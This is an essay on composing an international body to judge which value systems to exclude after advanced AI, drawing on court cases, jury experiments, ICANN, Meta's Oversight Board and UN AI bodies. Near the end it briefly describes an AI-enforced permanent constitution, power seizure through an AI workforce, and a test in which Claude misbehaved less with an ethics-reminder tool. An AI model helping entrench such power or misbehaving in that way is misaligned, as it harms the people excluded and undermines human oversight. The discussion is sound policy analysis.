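The pattern extends beyond France. The Court upheld Turkey's ban on headscarves at universities in 2005, by 16 votes to 1. The Committee ruled against Uzbekistan over a similar exclusion in 2004, and against Turkey in 2018. Membership may have mattered indirectly, because deference is riskier for a body that supervises many kinds of government than for one that supervises mostly democracies. If the Committee had allowed France a margin for its traditions, it would have found it difficult to refuse one to Uzbekistan, where the government used secularism to control religion.

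The Committee's reach is still uneven. The Tom Lantos Institute's *Handbook on the minority rights jurisprudence of the UN human rights treaty bodies* reports that far more states from the global North than from other regions have accepted individual complaints. A woman fined in France for covering her face can take her case to the Committee, but Iran has not accepted such complaints, so women punished there for uncovering their hair don't have that option.

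The matched cases are therefore good evidence that institutions reach different limits, but they do little to show that diversity is the reason. A diverse body following a rule of deference could well produce the Strasbourg results. For exclusion decisions, it is more useful to know that the Committee made the government give a reason for each restriction and then checked whether that reason applied to the person concerned.

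### A banned party and a crucifix

In one case, the European Court came close to making an exclusion decision itself. Turkey's Welfare Party, or Refah Partisi, won the most seats in the 1995 election and led a coalition government from 1996 to 1997. In January 1998, Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it for undermining secularism and barred several of its leaders from party politics for five years. The party complained to the European Court, where a chamber of seven judges upheld the ban by 4 votes to 3 in 2001. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel of 17, upheld it unanimously in 2003.

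The Grand Chamber relied mainly on statements by the party's leaders and members. Some had proposed letting each religious community live under its own law, some had called for sharia, and some had left open the use of force. The judges concluded that sharia was incompatible with the fundamental principles of democracy, and that a party in power had a real opportunity to act on such plans. They also concluded that Turkey did not have to wait for the party to do so.

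Defenders of the ruling can cite parties in European history that gained power through elections and then abolished elections. The three dissenters in 2001 argued that nothing in the party's constitution or programme opposed democracy, and that remarks scattered over several years, some by individual politicians, did not justify dissolving the country's largest party. They also saw no evidence that the party had tried to carry out an anti-democratic plan while in government.

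Critics also objected to the Court's description of sharia as "stable and invariable". Muslim jurists have disagreed about it for more than a thousand years. The Russian judge, Anatoly Kovler, voted with the majority but regretted that it had not looked more closely at sharia or at systems in which several bodies of law coexist. Greece, a member of the Court, was then applying Islamic inheritance law to its Muslim minority. Judges who knew more about such systems might still have upheld the ban, but on the narrower ground that the party might use force or impose religious law on people who did not want it.

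The consequences of the ban were at least reversible, which can give some comfort to those who think it was wrong. Former members of Refah, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party that won the election of November 2002, three months before the final judgment. Anyone who thinks Erdoğan later weakened Turkish democracy may conclude that the Court was right about the danger, or that banning a party does little to prevent it.

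*Lautsi v. Italy* concerned a symbol of the majority's religion. Soile Lautsi objected to the crucifixes in her sons' classrooms at an Italian state school. In 2009, a chamber of seven judges unanimously found a violation. Italy appealed, ten other states intervened on its side, and in 2011 the Grand Chamber reversed the decision by 15 votes to 2. It called the crucifix an "essentially passive symbol" and left the matter to Italy because European countries had no common practice.

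Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar and observant Jew, argued the case for eight of the intervening states. He told the judges that leaving the wall bare is not neutral either, because it favours the secular side in a dispute between religious and secular people. The dissenting judges answered that a state school must be neutral towards pupils who cannot choose to leave, and that pupils could tell from the crucifix which religion the state preferred.

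Critics contrast *Lautsi* with *Dahlab v. Switzerland* (2001), in which the Court upheld a ban on a teacher's headscarf and called the scarf a "powerful external symbol". They suspect that judges from mostly Christian countries shared a blind spot and found a crucifix harmless because it was familiar. The Grand Chamber said the cases differed because a teacher of young children has an influence that an object on a wall lacks.

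The government won both cases, so deference explains the results as well as prejudice does. Later cases that governments lost are better evidence. The Court ruled in 2013 for a British Airways employee who wanted to wear a small cross at work, in 2017 for a Muslim witness whom a Bosnian court had fined for wearing a skullcap, and in 2018 for a Muslim woman whom a Belgian judge had kept out of a courtroom because of her headscarf. These rulings make a simple bias against Islam less likely, but they do not rule out a milder one in the cases where the Court chose to defer.

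## Experiments on mixed and uniform groups

The French cases could not show whether membership matters, because the European Court and the Human Rights Committee differed in their rules as well as their members. An experiment can keep the rules fixed and change only the group's members. Some courts come close to this by assigning judges to cases at random.

A new member can affect a decision in three ways. She may know something the others don't. Her presence may make the others more careful, or more anxious to look fair, even if she says nothing. Or she may vote differently from the person she replaced, which changes the vote count without changing anyone's judgment.

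### Mock juries in Michigan

For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty. They watched a 30-minute video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault, then deliberated in 29 juries of six. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
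|---|---|---|
| Minutes of deliberation | 51 | 38 |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The extra facts came mainly from White jurors, who raised 5.3 new facts each in mixed juries and 4.3 in all-White ones. Black jurors raised 4.7 each. White jurors also made fewer errors in mixed juries. When someone mentioned racism in an all-White jury, another member always objected that it was irrelevant. Members made this objection in only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up.

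The jurors privately recorded a verdict after seeing who else was in their group but before the discussion began. In all-White groups, 51% of White jurors voted guilty, compared with 34% of White jurors and 23% of Black jurors in mixed groups.

These figures help separate the effect of adding Black jurors' votes from the effect of their presence on White jurors. An all-White jury would start with an average of about 3.0 guilty votes out of six. Replacing two White jurors with two Black jurors would lower the average to about 2.5 if the remaining White jurors voted as before. Instead, it fell to about 1.8 because the White jurors were more lenient too. More than half of the drop therefore came from White jurors responding to the jury's makeup before deliberation began.

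Sommers suspects that they wanted to avoid prejudice, but did not measure this directly. Lenient judgments also aren't necessarily accurate, because people who are trying to be fair can overcorrect. In *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial*, mock jurors convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, which the researchers had not expected. The gap was larger in the juries' verdicts than in the jurors' first votes.

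A questionnaire had some of the same effects as a mixed membership. In half of Sommers's juries, members first answered questions about racism in the legal system, and 34% of them voted guilty before discussion, compared with 47% of those who had answered neutral questions. But the questionnaire had no reliable effect on how many facts a jury discussed or how many errors it made.

The sample of 29 juries was small, and the people counting the facts could see each jury's racial make-up. Only one jury convicted, so Sommers could not compare verdicts.

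Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera (2022) came closer to testing whether better discussion leads to better verdicts. They showed 433 people either a stronger or a weaker case against a defendant. Diverse juries reasoned about the evidence at a more advanced level, but were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one, because the uniform juries also followed the evidence. A harder case might have left more room for improvement. In a second experiment, with 329 students, they used Monopoly money to make some students feel richer and more powerful than others. Groups that included both kinds of student also reasoned better, so a wish not to look racist cannot be the whole explanation.

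### Florida juries and American appeals panels

In two Florida counties, chance largely determined whether a day's jury pool included any Black people. Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, used this variation to study more than 700 felony trials between 2000 and 2010. When the pool was all White, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of White defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the rates were 71% and 73%, respectively.

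White defendants were convicted more often with the mixed pools, so those pools were not more lenient in general. Nobody can check whether the verdicts were correct, but the cases should have been similar on average for both kinds of pool. Some defendants must therefore have been convicted or acquitted because of which pool was called on the day of their trial. The study cannot fully explain why the pool mattered, since a Black member might serve on the jury or might only affect which other people the lawyers rejected.

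US federal appeals courts assign judges to panels of three more or less at random. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined politically contested areas of law. Panels of three judges appointed by Democratic presidents reached a liberal result 61% of the time. With one Republican appointee, the figure was 50%, although the two Democratic appointees could have outvoted the third judge. Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34% of the time, and 39% with one Democratic appointee.

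The newcomer's vote alone cannot produce these differences. The newcomer may persuade the others or threaten to expose a ruling that departs from existing law. Agreement within a uniform panel may also make its members more extreme.

Shared experience seems to matter in some areas and not others. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) looked at 13 areas of law and found consistent differences between male and female judges only in sex discrimination cases. In those cases, men were about 10 percentage points less likely than women to side with the person alleging discrimination, but they were more likely to do so when a woman sat with them. This fits the idea that women bring relevant information. *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment* (Erikson, 2022) reanalysed the data with stricter comparisons and found an effect of similar size.

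Kastellec's *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* found a larger effect in 182 affirmative action cases. Having a Black colleague made a judge about 20 percentage points more likely to uphold a programme, though this estimate rests on only 58 votes by judges who had such a colleague. Kastellec could not observe the judges' discussions but suggests that presence alone may matter, quoting Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that Thurgood Marshall, the first Black member of the Supreme Court, "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there".

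None of these studies establishes that mixed panels decide better. As the legal scholar Pauline Kim points out, that is hard to test when people disagree about what makes a decision better. The studies do show that some results depend on who happens to be on the panel. Party loyalty also affects results. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024) studied more than 400,000 appeals and found that panels' willingness to overturn a ruling depended partly on whether they shared the trial judge's party, even in cases with no ideological content.

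### A seat without much influence

In *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,694 people to 449 mock juries. Each jury had to agree unanimously on how severely to punish a company that had injured someone, a rule that ought to protect outnumbered members because any of them can refuse to agree. People of colour tended to favour harsher punishments, and after some discussion, jurors of every background privately favoured harsher ones if their jury had more people of colour. But juries that included people of colour gave no harsher verdicts than all-White juries.

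One reason was that White jurors with unusual views were better at pulling the verdict towards their own position than jurors of colour with equally unusual views, according to *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* on the Journal of Politics blog. Kim, Yang and Kim (2024) reran the analysis in *A Comment on "The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies"* and confirmed the main results.

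*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, 2025) analysed what people said in 407 such groups. White members spoke longer and stated their own preferences more often than members of colour. The gap was no smaller when a group had two people of colour instead of one, though the study could not show what would happen if people of colour made up half the group or more.

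Unanimity seems to help outnumbered judges more than outnumbered jurors. Sean Farhang and Gregory Wawro found that the norm of unanimity on appeals panels gives women influence over results even when men outnumber them. Judges hold equal rank and can publish a dissent, which may explain the difference. A delegate from a poor country on a multinational body might be more like the outnumbered juror, and this would not show in a list of members' nationalities.

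### Groups that already agree

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups drawn from a single city. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, and opinion within each group became more uniform. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, report that these changes also appeared in anonymous statements, so people were not merely conforming in public.

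This effect is not inevitable. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of people read balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups, question experts and answer the same survey before and after. Luskin, Sood and colleagues examined 21 of these polls in *Deliberative Distortions?*, with 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They found no general tendency for groups to become more extreme, or to move towards the views of their male, richer or better-educated members. If anything, opinions became slightly more moderate.

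Fishkin is one of that study's authors, so he was assessing his own method. The polls also differed from the Colorado experiment in having moderators and briefings as well as mixed groups, and any of these could explain the different results. The same is true of America in One Room, which brought 523 Americans to Dallas in 2019 (Bzdek, 2026, *Can deliberation save democracy?*). Fishkin and his colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most.

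Diversity among members does little to restrain a leaning that most of them share. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, juries tend to award far more in punitive damages than their median member favoured before deliberating. If the members of a multinational body were all mildly inclined to exclude a value system, deliberation might likewise make them determined to exclude it.

### Deliberation across borders

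Most of this evidence comes from one country. EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll held in Brussels in 2009, was more like the proposed body. It gathered 348 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union to discuss immigration and climate change in small groups of mixed nationality, with interpreters. Participants became more concerned about climate change and more inclined to vote for green parties.

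The 100 members of the 2021 Global Assembly, chosen by a lottery designed to reflect the world's population, met online for 68 hours to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. In their declaration, they called the Paris Agreement humanity's best chance and asked for laws against ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, which no international court could then prosecute as a crime in its own right. People from very different societies can therefore agree on a new limit, although the organisers chose the question and supplied the information booklet.

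Companies have begun to use the method for AI. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University ran a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities in all four countries thought AI had made a positive impact and accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. These conclusions suited Meta. The forum cannot show how foreigners influence people's views, because participants discussed the questions with people from their own country.

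None of the three projects can show whether people moved towards the views of outsiders or those of the organisers. A comparison group that only answers the surveys can show that an event changed opinions, but not whether the briefing or the other participants changed them. To separate these effects, organisers would have to give everyone the same briefing and randomly assign some people to mixed groups and others to groups of compatriots.

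### Where no verdict can be checked

An exclusion body's decisions couldn't be checked against a known correct answer, but its members would still make factual claims, such as whether a community lets its children leave. An observer could count errors in those claims, just as Sommers's assistants could count jurors' errors without knowing whether the defendant was guilty. Mixed membership could therefore improve accuracy here too, particularly if some members knew the way of life in question.

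The effect of being observed is less certain to carry over. White jurors in Michigan lived in a society that condemns racial prejudice, so they had a reason to guard against it in front of Black jurors. People rarely feel ashamed of despising a creed that everyone around them despises. The observer may also need to belong to the group under judgment. Kastellec's *Race, Context, and Judging on the Courts of Appeals* found that in death penalty appeals, adding a Black judge to a panel made relief more likely only when the defendant was Black. By analogy, members from Brazil and Korea might do little for a small Nigerian sect, and a body judging digital minds might have none among its members.

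Persuasion may be weakest on questions like those raised by exclusion decisions. Sunstein and colleagues found that in two areas, abortion and capital punishment, Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently, but the other judges on the panel did not affect their votes. The judges apparently voted according to their convictions. Exclusion decisions are more like those cases than like sex discrimination disputes, so a varied membership might alter many rulings just by changing the vote count, without members persuading each other.

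## Internet forums, company boards and the new UN bodies on AI

If a varied membership works mainly by changing the vote count, its effect depends largely on which members can vote. Governments may have no vote in the multistakeholder forums that help run the internet.

### Governments without a vote at ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, decides which endings web addresses can have, such as .com or .org. Its board has 16 voting directors, according to ICANN. A nominating committee picks eight of them. Six come from three organisations, one each for internet addresses, country endings such as .fr, and general endings such as .com. A committee for ordinary users picks one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. A committee of governments also has a representative on the board, who cannot vote. ICANN's bylaws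 require at least one director from each of five world regions and allow no more than five from any one region.

The risk of capture is greatest in the ICANN council that writes policy for general domain endings such as .com. One of its two houses belongs to the companies that run and sell domain names, and the other to commercial and non-commercial users. ISPCP, which represents internet service providers on the council, says this arrangement stops any single interest from dominating. But most motions need a majority in both houses, so the domain name companies can block rules they dislike, even though ICANN regulates them.

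In 2019, ICANN lifted the cap on .org prices, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed it. A few months later, an investment firm with ties to a former ICANN chief executive offered more than $1 billion for the registry that runs .org. ICANN's board refused to approve the sale in 2020, after charities protested and California's attorney general intervened.

The dispute over .xxx, a web address ending for pornography sites, shows how ICANN handles a conflict over values. In 2005, its board began negotiating a contract with the applicant, ICM Registry. Religious conservatives sent thousands of protest letters to the US Commerce Department, which oversaw ICANN at the time. The department asked for a delay. Much of the pornography industry also objected, fearing that governments would force it to use .xxx and then block the whole domain. The board rejected the application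 in 2007 by 9 votes to 5.

ICM took the matter to three independent arbitrators. In 2010 they found, by 2 to 1, that the board had already accepted the application as meeting its published criteria, and that it had not applied those criteria neutrally when it changed its mind. The governments' committee then told the board that no government actively supported .xxx and that several emphatically opposed it. The board approved it anyway in March 2011, by 9 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions.

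A council of states would probably have refused .xxx. The mixed membership of ICANN's board mattered mainly because it left governments without a vote, and there is little sign that directors from different cultures corrected each other's prejudices. The arbitrators mattered at least as much, because they made the board answer for departing from its own rules. The stakes were also lower than in an exclusion decision, since any government could still block .xxx at home.

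Governments have had more success when they objected as a group. A Turkish company applied for the domains .islam and .halal in 2012. The OIC objected, and the board refused both in 2018, although the governments' committee had never reached a consensus against them.

The Internet Governance Forum, which first met in 2006, avoids such disputes by making no binding decisions. People from any sector can attend its annual meeting, and the UN Secretary-General appoints a committee from governments, business, civil society and the technical community to plan the programme. Because the forum takes no votes, neither an interest group that captures it nor a minority that wins an argument there gains much.

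### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about whether to remove posts. Five of the original 20 members were from the United States. Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region had three each, and Latin America, South Asia and the Middle East had two each. The Board now has 21 members. A panel of five, including at least one member from the region concerned, considers each full case, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the panel's draft. The Board does not reveal who sat on a panel, so outsiders cannot check whether the regional member changed the result.

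The Board has considered local context in some rulings. One of its first cases, in 2021, concerned a Russian-language post written during the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The post used a word that literally means "wash bowls", which linguists told the Board was a play on an insulting name for Azerbaijanis. The Board upheld the post's removal, according to The Verge Today's *Facebook oversight board first rulings coronavirus misinformation hate speech*.

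Later that year, the Board restored a Burmese post that Facebook had removed as an attack on Chinese people. The post used a word that can mean either China or the Chinese, and the Board concluded from the rest of the post, which discussed Myanmar's military coup, that it referred to the Chinese state. The Verge Today's *Facebook oversight board myanmar china hate speech ruling decision* notes that the Board had no member from Myanmar, though it had members from Taiwan and Indonesia. In both cases, the decision depended on information about language, which the Board could get from translators and outside experts.

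A Polish case is harder to assess. In 2025, the Board ordered Meta to remove a post against immigration that used the word *Murzyn*, an old term for a Black person. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, objected that Meta's regional teams had not found that people consistently used the word as a slur. The Board therefore overruled the staff who knew the country best, but it was also taking one side of an argument among Poles, because Poland's language council had already advised against using the word in public. This is close to what Sen hoped outsiders would do. A body that relied only on Meta's local staff might have missed the Polish critics.

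Meta pays for the Board through an irrevocable trust, which is funded through 2027. This protects members from losing their pay over a single unwelcome ruling, but the Board will eventually need more money. Meta must carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts (Oversight Board, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*), but it only has to respond to recommendations about its policies.

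In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced an end to its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta's Oversight Board could only ask the company afterwards to assess the changes' effect on human rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*. Meta can therefore lose a case and then rewrite the rule the Board applied. The founders of an exclusion body would have the same power if they kept control of its criteria.

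### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They summarise research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

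More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Artificial Intelligence Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 21 men and 19 women. In February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Paraguay also voted against the list. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's links to a large state-owned bank.

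The members come from all five UN regions, but their careers are less varied than their nationalities. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight hold posts at universities in the United States, though only two are American. The member from Iran works at Carnegie Mellon. Of the eight African members, four have posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Most members are computer scientists, and the biographies mention one philosopher and no scholar of religion. This mix suits a panel that summarises research on AI, but it would be narrow for a panel that judged ways of life.

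Governments disagreed about how independent the Panel should be. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for the developing countries, reports that those countries wanted governments to have some say in the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from the technology industry, yet four members work mainly for big American technology companies.

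Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University criticised the Panel's first report soon after it came out in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, they point out that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not give amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. They also complain that it presents a smooth consensus, qualified only by the statement that "no member endorses every point", and does not explain how the Panel chose its priorities. They say none of this proves capture. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

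The missing record of disagreement matters most for a body that would judge values. If 40 people from different regions disagree and their report does not say how, readers don't get the information that the varied membership was meant to provide.

### The Global Dialogue, Washington and Beijing

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. Some people may still not have been able to afford to come. eTrade for all reports that Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that too many discussions of AI governance take place in Geneva.

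Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills, and that most other groups put safety first. A body made up only of states would therefore have had a different agenda from a mixed one. That does not make the governments' choice parochial, since poor countries have good reason to worry about being left behind.

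Neither UN body can rule on values. The Dialogue may discuss the "ethical, cultural, linguistic" implications of AI but cannot regulate, and the Panel's co-chairs declined even to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of growing agreement listed in the summary of the Geneva meeting. They include protecting human rights, and children in particular, throughout AI's development and use. In Sunstein's terms, this is agreement on general principles, and it leaves open which values a model may express or promote.

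Powerful states have also not committed fully to the UN's work on AI. The United States sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva. In September, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China supports a larger role for international bodies but is also building its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that by July, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it.

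The United States and China matter more than their two votes in the Assembly suggest. According to the Panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A UN ruling on acceptable values would have little effect on AI if both countries ignored it.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies already decide which requests their models refuse and how the models discuss contested subjects. Some have asked outsiders for advice. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt. Anthropic and a non-profit partner asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Anthropic later added a principle about disability from this exercise to the rules for its commercial models. All the participants were American, so the exercise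 could not reveal a prejudice that Americans share.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

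That figure is weak evidence that the rules suit the whole world. Everyone in the sample could read English, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preferences. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most gaps were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, subjects on which cultures might be expected to differ. But OpenAI looked for preferences the whole crowd shared and left cultural divisions for later research, so it set aside much of what an international sample could have shown.

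OpenAI then decided which suggestions to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, says that OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI refused to allow the tailored political content, citing the risk of political targeting on a large scale, and postponed allowing erotica. It was reasonably cautious about tailored messages, because participants judged one answer at a time and had no occasion to consider what millions of such messages might do. But participants could not appeal, and OpenAI did not ask them whether its final changes matched what they had meant.

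Anthropic has since consulted scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an experiment that came out of a discussion about how mentors help people keep to their values. Researchers gave the company's model, Claude, a tool it could use during a task to get a reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, although the researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to ask for it.

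This is a good example of outsiders contributing an idea that engineers might have missed, but the idea concerned how to make a model keep to its values, not which values it should have. Anthropic says the conversations might inform later changes to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out those values, but it has not named any change that came from them. The current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), thanks external reviewers, but Anthropic decides what it says.

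## Who should sit on a body that excludes values from the future after AI

Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution if it decides that the document is wrong, but a settlement among rival value systems might be impossible to revise. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a government or alliance that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent. The government or alliance would train an artificial general intelligence to enforce the text, make police and military robots obey it, and store copies of the system in many places. It could also reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. Two rival powers could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, and any values excluded by such a constitution or treaty could stay excluded for as long as civilisation lasts.

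The people who control advanced AI have the most to gain from a rule that excludes values. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Extreme power concentration* that a small group with a huge AI workforce could seize power over existing institutions. According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company could make a temporary technological lead permanent by claiming unowned resources in the solar system.

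But everyone with a share has some interest in excluding others. Suppose ten value systems hold equal shares and the body excludes one. If its share is divided equally among the other nine, each goes from 10% to about 11%. One remedy, supported by argument but not by evidence, is to hold the forfeited share in reserve instead. Nobody then gains from an exclusion, and the body can return the share if it reverses its decision.

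Some of those affected cannot sit on the body. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in Forethought's essay on compromise that much past moral progress came from wronged groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Developers could design digital minds that never complained about their servitude and even enjoyed it, so giving AI systems a seat might just give their developer another vote.

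An all-human body would also have a stake in some disputes, such as whether to let AI successors replace humans. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future must have recognisably human values, with the view that a great future must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge.

### The moral parliament

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed a model of how rival values might each influence a decision, meant for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) explains that the person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. If someone gives egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10%, the egoist delegates will usually get their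 way, but the utilitarian delegates can give up influence on other issues to win on the ones that matter most to them.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives a 40% chance to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a ban on eating pork. She would most enjoy the pork pie, which is the best choice under her most probable theory. Linguine with clams is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But a parliament of delegates representing these views would probably choose lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

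The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates believe that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. They look for such compromises because this belief makes even a small minority worth bargaining with. Kira can stipulate that her imaginary delegates do not know the actual rule, but real members would soon find out. A real lottery would be dangerous for exclusion decisions, because if 100 acceptable value systems each attracted 10% of the votes for exclusion, it would exclude about ten of them.

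Bargaining also works better in Kira's head than it would on an exclusion body, because every theory she takes seriously has delegates to defend it, while the body's members could make a deal at the expense of someone with no seat. Forethought distinguishes procedures that try to give everyone what they want from procedures that combine people's best guesses about what is right. Bargaining suits the division of resources, where the aim is to give everyone what they want. Deciding which values to exclude is a question about what is right, so members should judge it without making deals.

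### Five ways to fill the seats

The table rates how likely each problem is under five possible compositions. Domination here means that some members have far more influence than their votes give them. The ratings are judgements based on similar bodies, since nobody has tried any of the five on a decision like this.

| Composition | Local prejudice | Vote trading | Domination | Capture | Failure to exclude anything |
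|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates of states | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Independent experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| World lottery | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Seats for moral traditions | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Two chambers: experts and lottery | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Delegates of states sometimes correct each other's prejudices, as Pakistan's delegation did over the age of marriage in 1948. But when states negotiated the Genocide Convention, they removed the acts they feared being accused of, and in 2022 the Human Rights Council refused to debate Xinjiang. States can also buy votes or threaten to walk out.

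The evidence is more favorable to experts. Except in asylum cases, the home countries of UN Human Rights Committee members did little to predict their votes. The weaknesses of experts are a shared professional outlook and the influence of whoever drafts each decision.

Choosing members by lottery from the whole world would capture the large differences in values within countries, and the members would not take orders from any government. However, confident speakers can dominate a group of strangers, and whoever writes the briefing can sway every member at once. The 2021 Global Assembly showed that such a body can meet and agree on a text, but it did not have to judge anyone's way of life.

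Seats for traditions such as Catholicism, Confucianism or utilitarianism would bring in people who hold beliefs unfamiliar to other members. Anthropic's talks with religious and philosophical groups are a recent parallel, but they gave nobody a vote, so this row of the table rests on argument rather than direct evidence. Each tradition's leaders would probably take its seats, leaving out its dissenters. Permanent seats would also let traditions trade support over time, and a tradition with unusual practices would have a reason to protect those of others.

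In the two-chamber mix, experts establish the facts and draft a reason for exclusion, and people chosen by lottery accept or reject it. Both chambers must agree to an exclusion. Dividing the members this way makes the body less accurate. Suppose each chamber has 15 members who judge independently and are right 60% of the time. If each chamber decides by simple majority, the body wrongly excludes about 5% of acceptable value systems and rightly excludes 62% of unacceptable ones. If the same 30 people voted as a single body and needed 17 votes to exclude, they would still wrongly exclude about 5% of acceptable systems but would rightly exclude 71% of unacceptable ones.

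Having two chambers is therefore worthwhile only if the members of each tend to share mistakes that the other chamber does not make. This is plausible if one chamber consists of human rights professionals and the other of a random sample of the world's adults, but no study has measured it.

### A community that designs its believers

Suppose a religious community applies for a share. It plans to fill several galaxies with digital descendants designed to be happy, to believe its creed with complete certainty and never to want to leave. The community poses no threat outside its share. Critics call the plan servitude that its victims cannot recognise. Defenders reply that every religion raises its children to believe.

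Each body has 60 members and can admit the community, exclude it, or admit it on condition that the descendants can doubt and leave. Excluding it takes a two-thirds vote. The votes are invented, so they show how each composition could go wrong, but not how often.

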